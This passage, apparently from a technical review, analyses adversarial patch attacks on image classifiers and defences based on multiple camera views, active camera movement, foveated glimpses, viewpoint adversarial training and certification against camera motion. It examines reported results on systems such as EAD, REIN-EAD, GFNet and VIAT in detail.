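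The formula counts any majority of wrong views as a failure. If the system instead picks the most common answer, the correct answer can win with only two views out of five, provided the other three views all produce different wrong answers. An attacker can prevent this by aiming for a single wrong answer, as Athalye and colleagues did with the turtle.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about object tracking, another way for a self-driving car to combine frames. Tracking made attacks harder, but carefully designed ones still succeeded.

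### When the views are not independent

If the classifier always gave the same answer for all five views, voting would make no difference. The error rate would be 30% instead of 16% against the weaker attack, and 90% instead of 99% against the stronger one. Correlation between views therefore removes much of the benefit of voting against the weaker attack and some of the harm against the stronger one.

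Correlation also makes the positions of the views important. Suppose a patch on a mug fools the classifier from every position within a 120° arc around the mug, and the classifier is right from everywhere else. A single view from a random position gives the wrong label a third of the time. With five views from independent random positions, the majority is wrong 21% of the time. Five views a few degrees apart nearly always agree, so the majority is still wrong about a third of the time. But if the five views are evenly spaced around the mug, only one or two of them can fall within the arc, so the majority is always right.

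In their first experiments, Lu and colleagues noticed that when they took several images in the same setting, ordinary detector errors were fairly random, while the effects of an attack were consistent. Taking repeated photographs from one place can therefore average out the random errors without weakening the attack.

The road-sign errors cluster at longer distances. In one test by Eykholt and colleagues, stickers that looked like graffiti fooled the classifier from 11 of 15 positions. It was wrong at all seven positions 15 feet or further away, but right at three of the five positions at 5 feet. A vote over the five closest views would therefore have given the right answer, while any five of the distant views would have produced a wrong one.

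One of the signs that Lu, Sibai and Fabry printed behaved similarly. When the sign had trees behind it, Faster R-CNN missed it in all 17 distant frames but found it in 8 of the 11 closest. The detector missed a brighter print of the same pattern in 34 of 35 frames, near or far.

Lu and colleagues expected a rolling vote to start with many correctly classified frames, because they thought attacks were weaker at a distance. With the graffiti stickers, a car would collect the wrong answers first, and the correct ones would outnumber them only when the car had almost reached the sign. A robot that can choose its viewpoints could move close immediately, if its policy had learned that close views are more reliable.

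## What happens when the attacker plans for the camera's movement?

An adaptive attacker designs the patch against the policy that moves the camera and the fusion of its views, as well as the classifier. Wu and colleagues tested such attacks on EAD, their active defence, which takes four views of a face. Yang and colleagues tested them on its successor, REIN-EAD, which takes up to 16. Both systems keep a learned belief and use a trained policy to choose each movement.

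The adaptive attacks seldom worked on faces, but they fooled REIN-EAD on 29% of objects, compared with 4% for the best attack that ignored the defence. Every other defence in the comparison did worse. However, the researchers were attacking their own systems, and some of their attacks appear weaker than they could have been.

### An early attack on a moving agent

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* as the first study of adversarial attacks on agents that move through a scene. Their agent walked through a simulated house to answer a question, such as which room a chessboard was in. It answered from a series of recent views, so fooling it in one view might not change the answer.

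The attack gives each recent view a weight, which measures how strongly the probability of the correct answer depends on the network's features for that view. It then alters the shape or texture of objects in the three views with the highest weights, including objects that the question doesn't mention. To hide the fact that the chessboard was in the living room, the attack altered a sofa and a laptop, which the agent relied on to recognise the room.

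The program averages over five camera positions around each object so that the changes work from several angles. Liu and colleagues report that this attack was stronger than earlier 3D attacks that ignored the agent's history. It also worked when a different program rendered the scene.

This attack exploits the memory that normally helps a moving system. If an early view has a lasting influence on the system's belief, an attacker can concentrate on that view. But the attacker in this experiment could alter several objects in a computer model of the house, which requires far more access than putting a sticker on a mug.

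### Four attacks on EAD and REIN-EAD

**Averaging over possible movements.** The attacker looks for the patch *p* that maximises the average loss of the system's final answer when the camera moves at random:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_T\sim U}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(o'_0,o'_1,\dots,o'_T),\,y\big)$$

Here the *a* terms are camera movements, *U* is a uniform distribution over the permitted ones, and each *o*′ is an image of the patched face or object. This is expectation over transformation applied to a sequence, because *f* now combines all the views before producing an output. The attacker accounts for this fusion but not for the policy, and so optimises the patch for every path the camera could take, including many that the policy would never select.

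The attacker can corrupt the system's belief by maximising the distance between the belief after a series of views with the patch and the belief after the same views without it. This can change the belief a great deal without changing the answer, because the attack doesn't aim directly for a wrong answer.

**Keeping the camera still.** If the policy's output is zero, every later image repeats the first one and the system gains no new evidence. The attacker therefore tries to increase the loss and reduce the movement *a* at the same time:

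$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\hat y,\,y)-c\,\lVert a\rVert^2\Big]$$

The constant *c*, which the researchers set to 100 after a search, controls how much weight the attack gives to keeping the camera still. Wu et al. and Yang et al. both print a plus sign instead of the minus, which would reward large movements. This is probably a misprint, since both describe the aim as a stationary camera. If their program used the printed sign, the attack did the opposite of what they intended.

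The attacker can also target the whole sequence, calculating how each point of the patch affects the final answer through every image, belief update and camera movement. Of the four attacks, only this one follows the camera along the path the policy actually takes, so in principle it should be the strongest. It also needs nearly 90 GB of memory for four steps. Discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed reduced this enough to attack EAD's four steps, but Yang and colleagues could not extend the attack to REIN-EAD's 16.

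### Results on faces

The attacker's patch was a pair of printed glasses covering 8% of the image. The attacker wants the system either to accept the wearer as a particular other person (impersonation) or to fail to recognise the wearer (dodging). The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
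| Averaging over movements | 8.33% | 4.21% | 22.11% | 8.16% |
| Corrupting the belief | 1.04% | 2.11% | 10.11% | 3.06% |
| Keeping the camera still | 9.38% | 2.17% | 16.84% | 2.06% |
| Whole sequence | 7.29% | Not achieved | 15.79% | Not achieved |

In their main results, Yang and colleagues give REIN-EAD's worst-case attack success rates as 7.37% for impersonation and 14.43% for dodging, both higher than any of its figures in the table. The 7.37% equals the success rate of Face3DAdv, an attack that allows for changes of camera angle but not for the defence. The 14.43% matches no other figure in the paper, though Face3DAdv's 13.54% is close.

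Face3DAdv did better against REIN-EAD than the attacks designed to beat that defence. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse a patch made without that knowledge, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as well. The adaptive attacks fell short by three points for impersonation and five for dodging, which suggests that they did not produce the best available patches. Against EAD, the best adaptive attack did better than Face3DAdv, as expected.

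The samples are also small, as the researchers attacked only 100 pairs of faces. REIN-EAD's 7.37% is consistent with 7 successful attacks on 95 pairs, and EAD's 9.38% with 9 on 96. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4 to 14% and 5 to 17%, so the impersonation results do not show that REIN-EAD is more robust than EAD. The intervals for the worst dodging results, 14.43% and 22.11%, also overlap.

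The drop from 22.11% to 8.16% when averaging over movements is too large to be due to chance. But this attack did worse than Face3DAdv against REIN-EAD, so part of the drop may come from a weaker attack rather than a better defence.

### More views, better fusion or better choices?

Wu and colleagues also measured impersonation under adaptive attack while adding the parts of EAD one at a time.

| System | Attack success rate |
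|---|---|
| Single view, no defence | 98% |
| Random movement, ordinary network on several views | 77% |
| Random movement, learned fusion | 31% |
| Learned policy and learned fusion | 16% |
| The same, trained on images with random patches | 8% |

Taking several random views lowers the attack's success rate by 21 percentage points, and learning how to combine them lowers it by another 46, to 31%. The learned policy then reduces it to 16%.

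The learned policy may account for less of the improvement than the results suggest. The averaging attack assumes that the camera moves at random, so it prepares for the wrong paths when the system uses a learned policy. That system could therefore perform better than the one with random movement even if its views were no better. The whole-sequence attack removes this mismatch, but Wu and colleagues did not report its results for the intermediate versions.

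### Results on objects

The object test is much larger, with 1,192 scanned objects in 176 categories. Yang and colleagues put a patch on the front of each object, covering 20% of its bounding box. The camera could move up to 90° to either side and from level with the object to directly overhead.

They compared REIN-EAD with several passive defences. DOA uses adversarial training. PatchZero, Segment and Complete, and DIFFender purify the image. DIFFender does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The table gives the highest success rate among six attacks not tailored to the defence, and the adaptive attack's success rate.

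| Defence | Best non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| PatchZero | 9.06% | 80.65% |
| DOA | 7.30% | 59.75% |
| Segment and Complete | 11.15% | 57.01% |
| DIFFender | 61.40% | 45.08% |
| REIN-EAD | 4.34% | 28.96% |

Before the adaptive test, PatchZero looked almost as good as REIN-EAD. Once the attacker planned for it, PatchZero failed on four objects in five.

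REIN-EAD's attack success rate of 28.96% fits 307 successful attacks on the 1,060 objects that it classified correctly without a patch. With that many objects, its 16-point lead over DIFFender, the best passive defence under adaptive attack, is not due to chance. DIFFender is probably weaker than its result under adaptive attack indicates, because a non-adaptive attack fooled it 61.40% of the time. If each defence is judged by its worst result, REIN-EAD's nearest competitor is Segment and Complete, at 57.01%.

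However, the adaptive attacks differed between defences, so a lower figure can mean a stronger defence or a weaker attack. On objects, Yang and colleagues attacked REIN-EAD only by averaging over movements, because that had worked best against it on faces. An attack that kept the camera still had been slightly better than averaging at impersonation against EAD, so the attacks can rank differently on different systems.

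The best non-adaptive attack on REIN-EAD succeeded only 4.34% of the time, even though it had also averaged over the camera's full range of movement. The adaptive attack, which targeted the classifier and the defence together, succeeded almost seven times as often. Much of REIN-EAD's protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing how the defence combined the views, and the camera's movement was not the main obstacle.

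These results also qualify the headline claims. Wu and colleagues report that EAD cut the average attack success rate by 95% across attacks not used in its training, and Yang and colleagues claim a 95% reduction for REIN-EAD across a range of tasks. That claim holds for non-adaptive attacks on objects, where the strongest attack's success rate fell from 96.19% to 4.34%. Under adaptive attack, the reduction on objects was 71%. In the worst cases that Yang and colleagues report for faces, it was 93% for impersonation and 86% for dodging.

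### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

A white-box attacker normally improves a patch by calculating the gradient, which measures how a small change to each point of the patch would affect the loss. If the gradient is close to zero, extremely large or misleading, the search stalls. A patch that fools the system may still exist, and another method may find it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that seven of the nine published defences they examined relied on hiding the gradient, and they broke six of those completely and the other partly. One of their methods runs the real defence on the image but substitutes a simpler function when calculating the gradient. When Yang and colleagues used this method against JPEG compression, the defence failed on every object.

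Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 further defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. An attack meant to be adaptive can still be poorly matched to the defence.

EAD shows signs of this problem. The whole-sequence attack used the real policy, yet it succeeded less often than the attack that assumed random movement, by 15.79% to 22.11% for dodging. Wu and colleagues suggest that vanishing or exploding gradients may have weakened it. If each step halves the effect of a change to the patch, one-sixteenth of the effect remains after four steps, but only about one part in 65,000 after 16. If each step doubles the effect, it grows about 65,000-fold over 16 steps. A longer sequence of views can therefore make an attack harder to calculate even if the system is just as easy to fool.

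The memory limit also can't be relied on for security, because an attacker with more hardware might be able to run the whole-sequence attack over all 16 steps. Yang and colleagues ran it on one graphics card, but used eight of the same type to train REIN-EAD. An attacker could also design a patch for the first four steps and try it on the full system, but Yang and colleagues don't report testing this.

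Some evidence favours REIN-EAD. If hidden gradients were its only protection, gradient-free attacks should succeed more often than gradient-based ones. Yang and colleagues tried two gradient-free attacks on objects, with up to 10,000 queries each, and neither succeeded more than 3.87% of the time. But they do not say whether the queries went to the full moving system, and these attacks need many more attempts to find a good patch.

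### When the system is confidently wrong

REIN-EAD's training penalises high entropy on the grounds that uncertain predictions are characteristic of adversarial examples. But entropy measures only confidence, as with the bowls with painted-on handles, so the penalty does not apply when a patch produces a confident wrong answer.

The loss does register such an error, because it depends on the probability given to the true class. If a patched mug gets 0.97 for "lampshade" and 0.02 for "mug", the loss is 5.6 bits. With those two probabilities swapped, the loss is 0.04 bits, while the entropy is unchanged. REIN-EAD's training uses the loss as well as the entropy, and its policy earns a reward at each step for reducing the loss. Yang and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on entropy:

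$$r_t=\mathcal{L}_{t-1}-\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_t\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_t=H_{t-1}-\gamma\,H_t$$

Here *t* counts the steps and γ is a discount of 0.95. A policy with the entropy reward gains just as much by moving to a view where the patch produces a confident "lampshade" as to one that shows the handle clearly. The researchers warn that this reward may encourage confident mistakes.

With the entropy reward, Face3DAdv succeeded in 11.42% of impersonation attempts. The comparison table gives 4.21% for the standard reward, but the figures in that row seem to be shifted by one column, since the main results give 7.37%. With about 95 pairs, the difference between 7.37% and 11.42% is only four pairs, so the experiment is a weaker reason to distrust an entropy reward than the arithmetic is.

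Training with the true labels does not remove the danger, because the system has no labels once it is in use. It has only learned which movements usually help against the patches in its training data. Wu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, EAD's policy would choose the view expected to reduce uncertainty the most. But that expectation is an average over the training scenes and patches. An attacker who designs a patch afterwards can look for an exception, where more views make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

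### Attacks still to test

None of the reported attacks on REIN-EAD maximises the error along the path the camera actually takes. The attacks that average over movements and corrupt the belief both assume random movement, and the remaining attack is designed to stop the camera from moving. An attacker might do better by steering the camera towards the views where the patch is most effective. This could work because the policy chooses each movement from the belief, which the patch influences.

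The attacker also could not choose where to put the patch, which was always on the glasses or in the middle of the object's front. In one failure that Yang and colleagues describe, a patch covered the face of a green doll, and REIN-EAD kept classifying the doll as broccoli as the camera moved. An attacker who searched for the best position could try to hide every object's distinguishing feature in this way, for example by covering the place where a mug's handle joins its body.

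Attackers can also use larger patches. When Yang and colleagues enlarged the glasses from 8% to 12% of the image, Face3DAdv's success rate at dodging REIN-EAD rose from 13.54% to 34.02%, even though the attack did not account for the defence. They report no results for adaptive attacks on faces with patches larger than 8%.

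## Does moving the gaze within one image give similar protection?

People often take a second look at an object without walking round it. Their eyes jump from point to point, and only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, provides a sharp image. Some classifiers imitate this by examining several parts of a single photograph in detail. Each location is called a fixation, and the piece of image around it is called a glimpse. These classifiers resist some attacks better than ordinary ones do, but most of the evidence comes from attacks designed for other networks.

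### What a second look can add

A camera that moves collects a new observation. A glimpse *g*(*o*) is only a function of the image *o* that the system already has, so it cannot contain more information about the class *y*:

$$I\big(y;\,g(o)\big)\le I(y;\,o)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the image or the glimpse reduces the entropy of *y* on average. If the mug's body hides the handle, no set of crops of that image can reveal the handle.

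The inequality limits what the image contains, but a network may use only part of that. Classifiers usually shrink a photograph before processing it. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a 50-pixel-wide handle to about three pixels, while a crop from the original shows the handle clearly. A crop can also leave out a misleading background or a patch some distance from the handle.

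Experiments on gaze also tend to use a different kind of attack. Most add faint perturbations across an entire stored image, and moving a camera does little to weaken these. The attacks' success rates are therefore not comparable with those for printed glasses and stickers.

### GFNet and FALcon

In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested two existing systems that were not designed as defences.

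GFNet first processes the whole image, shrunk from 224 to 96 pixels across. From this it makes an initial prediction, and a policy picks the centre of the next glimpse, a 96-pixel square cut from the full-size image that covers about 18% of it. A recurrent network combines each glimpse with the earlier ones and updates the prediction. Training rewards the policy when a glimpse raises the probability of the correct class. GFNet normally stops once its confidence is high enough, but Mukherjee and colleagues made it take every step.

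Ibrayev, Nagaraj and colleagues, in *Exploring Foveation and Saccade for Improved Weakly-Supervised Localization*, designed FALcon to locate objects. At each of 20 points spread over the image, a network processes a small glimpse and either discards it or extends it up, down, left or right until it seems to contain the whole object. FALcon keeps the resulting box with the highest confidence, and an ordinary ResNet50 classifies that region. Unlike GFNet, FALcon does not combine evidence from several glimpses in its final answer.

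### Two to three times more robust than what?

Mukherjee and colleagues attacked 50,000 ImageNet images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. In this black-box transfer attack, they calculated the changes on a ResNet34, an ordinary classifier that takes in the whole image at once, and then gave the altered images to the other systems. The simplest method, PGD, repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are variants that transfer better to other networks.

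| System | No attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 31.46% | 20.20% | 11.61% |
| FALcon | 72.97% | 49.83% | 37.01% | 29.40% |
| GFNet | 75.88% | 57.82% | 48.60% | 41.17% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 47.91% | 47.63% | 47.37% | 47.16% |

The claim that the gaze systems are two to three times more robust is based on the ratio of accuracies under attack. In this table, GFNet's accuracy is 1.8 to 3.5 times that of ResNet50, and FALcon's is 1.6 to 2.5 times. A ratio looks large when the baseline is low. Under VMI-FGSM, GFNet is wrong on 59% of images and ResNet50 on 88%, so GFNet makes about a third fewer errors.

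The researchers also calculated attacks on ResNet50 itself. Its accuracy fell to zero, while GFNet kept 52% under PGD. But ResNet50 faced a white-box attack and GFNet a transferred one, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of gaze. FALcon's score in this test is uncertain because the main results give 37.54% under PGD, while a supplementary table gives 31.73% and lists 37.54% under a looser scoring method.

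The advantage was smaller when the attack came from a different type of network. Mukherjee and colleagues used three vision transformers to alter 1,000 images. GFNet beat ResNet50 by 3 to 9 percentage points. FALcon roughly matched ResNet50 on images altered by two of the transformers and did worse on those altered by the third, scoring 21.0% to ResNet50's 32.0%.

In the journal version of the study, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2025) state the benefit more modestly, as a 2 to 21% increase in accuracy under transfer attacks. They also report that using predictions from several fixations improved performance by 1.5 to 2 times on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel. That gain does not depend on the quality of an attack, but some of it could come from extra guesses if a correct prediction from any fixation counted.

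### Shrinking the image does much of the work

GFNet's first step shrinks the image, which also blurs a perturbation made of fine pixel patterns. To measure this effect, Mukherjee and colleagues shrank the attacked images and gave them to the ordinary ResNet50.

| System | No attack | PGD from ResNet34 | PGD from ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, full-size image | 76.15% | 31.46% | 0.00% |
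| ResNet50, image shrunk to 128 pixels | 64.42% | 54.10% | 51.41% |
| ResNet50, image shrunk to 96 pixels | 52.42% | 46.03% | 46.00% |
| GFNet with 128-pixel glimpses | 76.70% | 55.46% | 45.98% |
| GFNet with 96-pixel glimpses | 75.88% | 57.82% | 51.85% |

Shrinking the image to 128 pixels, without any fixations, gives ResNet50 about 86% of the improvement that the better GFNet achieves against PGD attacks generated from ResNet34. Against PGD attacks generated from ResNet50, shrinking the image works better than GFNet with 128-pixel glimpses.

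GFNet's real advantage in this comparison is that it keeps its accuracy on clean images. ResNet50 loses 12 points at 128 pixels, probably because it was trained on larger images and GFNet on small ones. An ordinary network trained on small images would be a fairer control, because it would separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of moving the gaze.

The protection also weakens if the attacker knows about the shrinking. When the researchers shrank the images before calculating the perturbation, GFNet's accuracy with 96-pixel glimpses fell to 34.40% for PGD from ResNet34 and 17.96% for PGD from ResNet50. Some of that loss may occur because an image already reduced to 96 pixels has no finer detail to zoom into. GFNet still did much better than ResNet50, which scored 13.24% and 0.30% on the same small images.

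### What the fixation maps show

To find out whether the starting point matters, Mukherjee and colleagues drew one map of FALcon's 20 initial fixations for the clean image and one for the attacked image. Each map marks the points from which FALcon found a possible object and shows whether the resulting box was classified correctly.

The attack reduced the number of starting points that led to an object and the number that led to the correct class, but it rarely affected all starting points equally. In one photograph of a goldfish, FALcon gave wrong answers from several starting points and the right one from a point near the fish's head. In another photograph, the attack made FALcon detect a false object far from the real one. Across 1,000 images, the share of detected boxes with the correct label fell under attack but stayed well above zero.

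A system can use this variation only if it can identify which fixation to use, and the maps distinguish good points from bad ones using the true label. FALcon uses the most confident box, but the perturbation may have caused a confident wrong prediction there. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also counted FALcon as correct if any box on its final list gave the right class. Under PGD from ResNet34, this raised its measured accuracy from 49.83% to 53.76%.

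Even choosing perfectly among the listed boxes would thus add only about four points. FALcon, using a single box, was already 18 points ahead of ResNet50, so most of its advantage must come from how it selects and resizes that box, not from disagreement among fixations.

### Attacks through the fixation process

All of these attacks came from passive networks. They show that perturbations designed for one way of processing an image transfer less well to another. They do not show how GFNet or FALcon would perform against someone who targets the glimpses directly by solving

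$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_1(o+\delta),\dots,g_T(o+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the largest change allowed to any colour value, and the *g* terms are the glimpses that the policy takes. This is an adaptive attack like those on EAD, but it is easier for the attacker because all the glimpses come from one image, and the attacker can alter every pixel of it. Mukherjee and colleagues present their work as a study of inherent robustness, not as a defence, and expect others to develop white-box attacks on such systems.

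Earlier work on foveation gives a reason to run those attacks. Luo and colleagues proposed in 2015 that applying a network to a selected region of an image could weaken adversarial perturbations. In 2020, Reddy Vuyyuru and colleagues sampled the image more densely near a fixation point, as the retina does, and found some protection against small perturbations. In *SAFER-AiD* (2025), Liu, Ts'o and colleagues tested that method against Auto-PGD, a stronger white-box attack. Its accuracy was zero even when the attack could change colour values by only 1 in 255.

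The SAFER-AiD system divides the image into 16 squares. In each of three glimpses, it keeps one square in full and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere. A network then reconstructs the whole image from these samples and passes it to an ordinary classifier. Together, the glimpses use only about a third of the pixels, so most of the perturbation never reaches the classifier.

Liu and colleagues compared learned fixations with random ones. They altered 2,000 images by up to 16/255, using four vision transformers in turn, and tested each set on seven other transformers. The table averages their results over the four transformers used to alter the images.

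| How the system processed the image | TGR attack | MI-FGSM attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.2% | 28.6% |
| SAFER-AiD, random fixations | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER-AiD, learned fixations | 32.9% | 40.0% |

Most of the protection does not depend on where the system looks. Sampling and reconstructing the image adds 8 to 12 points, and choosing the fixations adds about 4 more. That additional gain is consistent, since the learned policy did better in all 56 combinations of attack, source and target. Most of EAD's improvement likewise came from random camera movement and learned fusion.

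These were again transfer attacks. Liu and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD through a version with five hand-picked fixations. With a ResNet18 classifier, this version scored 23.3% when the attack could change colour values by 1 in 255, and 6.2% at 4 in 255. The full system with learned fixations scored 28.6% and 8.8%, but the attack could not calculate a gradient through the gaze policy. They accept that this was not a fair test of the policy, since the higher scores may only reflect a weaker attack.

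In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full white-box test. Their network divides the image into tiles, adds information from each tile's surroundings, and selects which tiles to process at every layer. It does this in a single pass, so its "fixations" are simultaneous rather than sequential. They computed 12 attacks on the network exactly as it runs in use, with images from 100 ImageNet classes.

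With about half the tiles selected, the network with fixations averaged 33.3% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for DeiT-S, a similar transformer without fixations. Akkaya and colleagues call this a 27% improvement. Both averages include a random-noise test on which each network scored about 75%, and without it they drop to roughly 29.7% and 22.3%. Under the MI-FGSM attack at 8 in 255, the network with fixations scored only 3.1%, compared with 0.9% for DeiT-S.

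Selecting tiles was not the main cause of the average gain. A version that processed every tile scored 32.5%, less than a point below the version that selected half. But when the researchers trained the network to keep only about 20% of the tiles, average accuracy under attack rose to 45.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 84.5% to 75.4%.

That last version also shows a warning sign of hidden gradients, because it scored 46.7% against Auto-PGD but 16.6% against the simpler MI-FGSM with the same limit on the perturbation. Each tile is either selected or not, so an attacker has no gradient for changing the selection. The network uses a smoother form of selection in training, which an attacker could use to calculate a gradient, but Akkaya and colleagues did not use it in their attacks. The true robustness could therefore be lower.

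### Which failures need a new viewpoint

Whether another fixation can replace a camera movement depends on why the classifier failed.

| Cause of the error | Another fixation | A new viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The object is small in a large photograph | Recovers detail lost in shrinking | Moves the camera closer |
| The background is misleading | Crops it out | May replace it |
| A patch is visible away from the handle | Can exclude the patch | Can shrink or hide the patch |
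| A patch covers the distinguishing feature | Cannot show what is underneath | Helps if the feature is visible from another side |
| The mug's body hides the handle | Cannot help | Reveals the handle if the camera can reach that side |
| The object is in an unfamiliar pose | Leaves the pose unchanged | Can reach a more familiar view |
| Someone has altered the pixels after capture | Weakens some attacks made for other networks | Helps little if the attacker can alter each new image |

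A deployed system may not need a gaze policy to cope with misleading backgrounds. *From Clutter to Clarity* (2026) points out that standard training often relies on a spurious correlation between the label and the background, and proposes instead training an ordinary classifier on crops around the object, with the fixation point shifted at random.

A fixation can also make an adversarial patch more harmful. If the patch is the most striking thing on a mug, a gaze policy that looks for informative regions may zoom in on it and crop out the handle. The policy can then only look elsewhere in the same photograph. A movable camera could make the same mistake, but it could later move to the other side of the mug, where the patch is out of sight.

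## When is moving the camera better than the alternatives?

Moving a camera around an object, such as a mug, can correct errors that looking at a second point from the same position cannot, but it takes time and requires a robot arm, a vehicle or a drone. Engineers can instead train the classifier on difficult viewpoints, install several fixed cameras, or prove that small camera movements will not change the classifier's output. Moving the camera is worthwhile mainly when the first image lacks the evidence needed to identify the object and a mistake would do far more harm than the delay and expense of moving.

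### Training on the worst viewpoints

ViewFool searches for viewpoints that mislead a classifier. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned that search into a training method called VIAT (viewpoint-invariant adversarial training). It solves

$$\min_{W}\sum_{i}\max_{q_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_i}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_W(R_i(s)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,H(q_i)\Big]$$

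Here *W* is the classifier's weights and *R<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) is object *i* rendered from viewpoint *s*. The inner maximisation is ViewFool's problem. For each object, it finds a spread-out distribution *q<sub>i</sub>* of viewpoints from which the current classifier misclassifies it. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those viewpoints. This changes which viewpoints fool the classifier, so training alternates between the two steps.

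ViewFool needed eight hours per object on one graphics card, or nearly a year for a single pass over 1,000 objects. Ruan and colleagues cut the time per object to about three minutes with a faster renderer. They also replaced ViewFool's single bell-shaped distribution of viewpoints with a mixture of 15, because an object can have several regions of bad viewpoints, and a classifier trained on only one may keep failing in the others. To save more time, they update the distributions for only some objects in each class after the first round. They can also reuse one object's viewpoints for another in its class, because classifiers tend to fail on objects of the same class, such as sofas, from similar angles.

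They built 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 classes and kept a tenth of the objects for testing. The table compares VIAT with adding other rendered views to the training data, for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary photos | ResNet-50, adversarial viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ordinary photos | ViT-B/16, adversarial viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
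| With common views added | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| With random views added | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

VIAT adds more than 50 points for both networks and hardly changes their accuracy on ordinary photographs. Random views, with no search for bad viewpoints, give about half of that gain for ResNet-50 and 71% for the transformer.

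The gains on real objects are much smaller. On frames from Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects, VIAT raised ResNet-50's average accuracy over five kinds of object from 70.9% to 73.2%. Accuracy on mugs rose from 97.67% to 99.07%, while accuracy on chairs stayed below 40%, so most of the errors on chairs probably have causes other than viewpoint. Ordinary videos seldom show an object from its worst angles, so a method that targets those angles has less to correct.

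Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Omniview-Tuning*, estimate that VIAT takes about 400 GPU hours for ResNet-50 and 1,000 objects, which makes it impractical for large models such as CLIP. Their newer method doesn't need to search by rendering. It uses 4.6 million captioned images of roughly 100,000 objects, each photographed or rendered from many sides. For each object, the method finds the centre of the embeddings of its views, picks the five views furthest from that centre, and trains the model to move their embeddings closer to it. This training changes less than 5% of the model's parameters.

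On four tests of unusual viewpoints, Omniview-Tuning raised the average accuracy of three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, by 9.6, 10.2 and 8.9 points. These averages are probably inflated, because by far the largest gains came on ImageNet-V+, a benchmark made from the same collection of 1,000 synthetic objects as VIAT's data. Omniview-Tuning's training images also draw on that collection. Without ImageNet-V+, the average gains are 5.3, 7.8 and 6.4 points.

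A stronger starting model also gained less. The largest version of MetaCLIP, a later relative of CLIP, improved by only 1.8 points over the four tests. Scores on other tests can also fall. The smallest OpenCLIP model dropped from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R, a test of artistic renditions of objects.

Training of this kind adds little or no delay when the classifier runs, so it is the natural first thing to try for unfamiliar poses. It cannot reveal a hidden handle, and it gives no particular protection against a patch, because the training objects have no patches on them.

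### Several fixed cameras

Fixed cameras don't have to move, and they don't need a trained policy. They also lose little accuracy if engineers place them well, as the fixed ring in the pairwise study showed.

Fixed cameras that fire together cope better with moving objects than a single travelling camera does, because they all record the object in the same pose. If someone turns a mug between two of the travelling camera's images, the system may look for the handle on the wrong side.

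A patch on one side of the mug cannot be visible to all the fixed cameras, but an attacker who finds out where they are can optimise the patch for those few viewpoints. A moving camera is harder to plan for only if its path is hard to predict, and an attacker with a copy of the policy that controls the camera can predict that path.

Whether it is cheaper to install extra fixed cameras or move a single camera depends on how many objects pass through one place. Suppose three extra cameras cost 3,000 units to install, while moving a single camera costs 4 units per object. Ignoring running costs, the fixed cameras are cheaper after 750 objects. A factory line reaches that number quickly, but a household robot may find each mug in a different room, and installing extra cameras in every room would be impractical.

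### Certifying an answer against camera motion

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change under a stated kind of disturbance. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, describe what they believe is the first for camera movement. They replace the original classifier with a smoothed one, which averages the class probabilities over many small random movements ε of the camera:

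$$g(o)=\arg\max_y\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)}\;p\big(y\mid\varphi(o,\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here φ(*o*, ε) is the image the camera would record after moving by ε, and σ sets the typical size of the movements. Suppose the leading class has an average probability of at least *p<sub>A</sub>* and every other class at most *p<sub>B</sub>*. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer after any movement α along that axis for which

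$$|\alpha|<\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 10 cm and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the guarantee extends to 12.8 cm. With 0.8 and 0.2, it shrinks to 8.4 cm.

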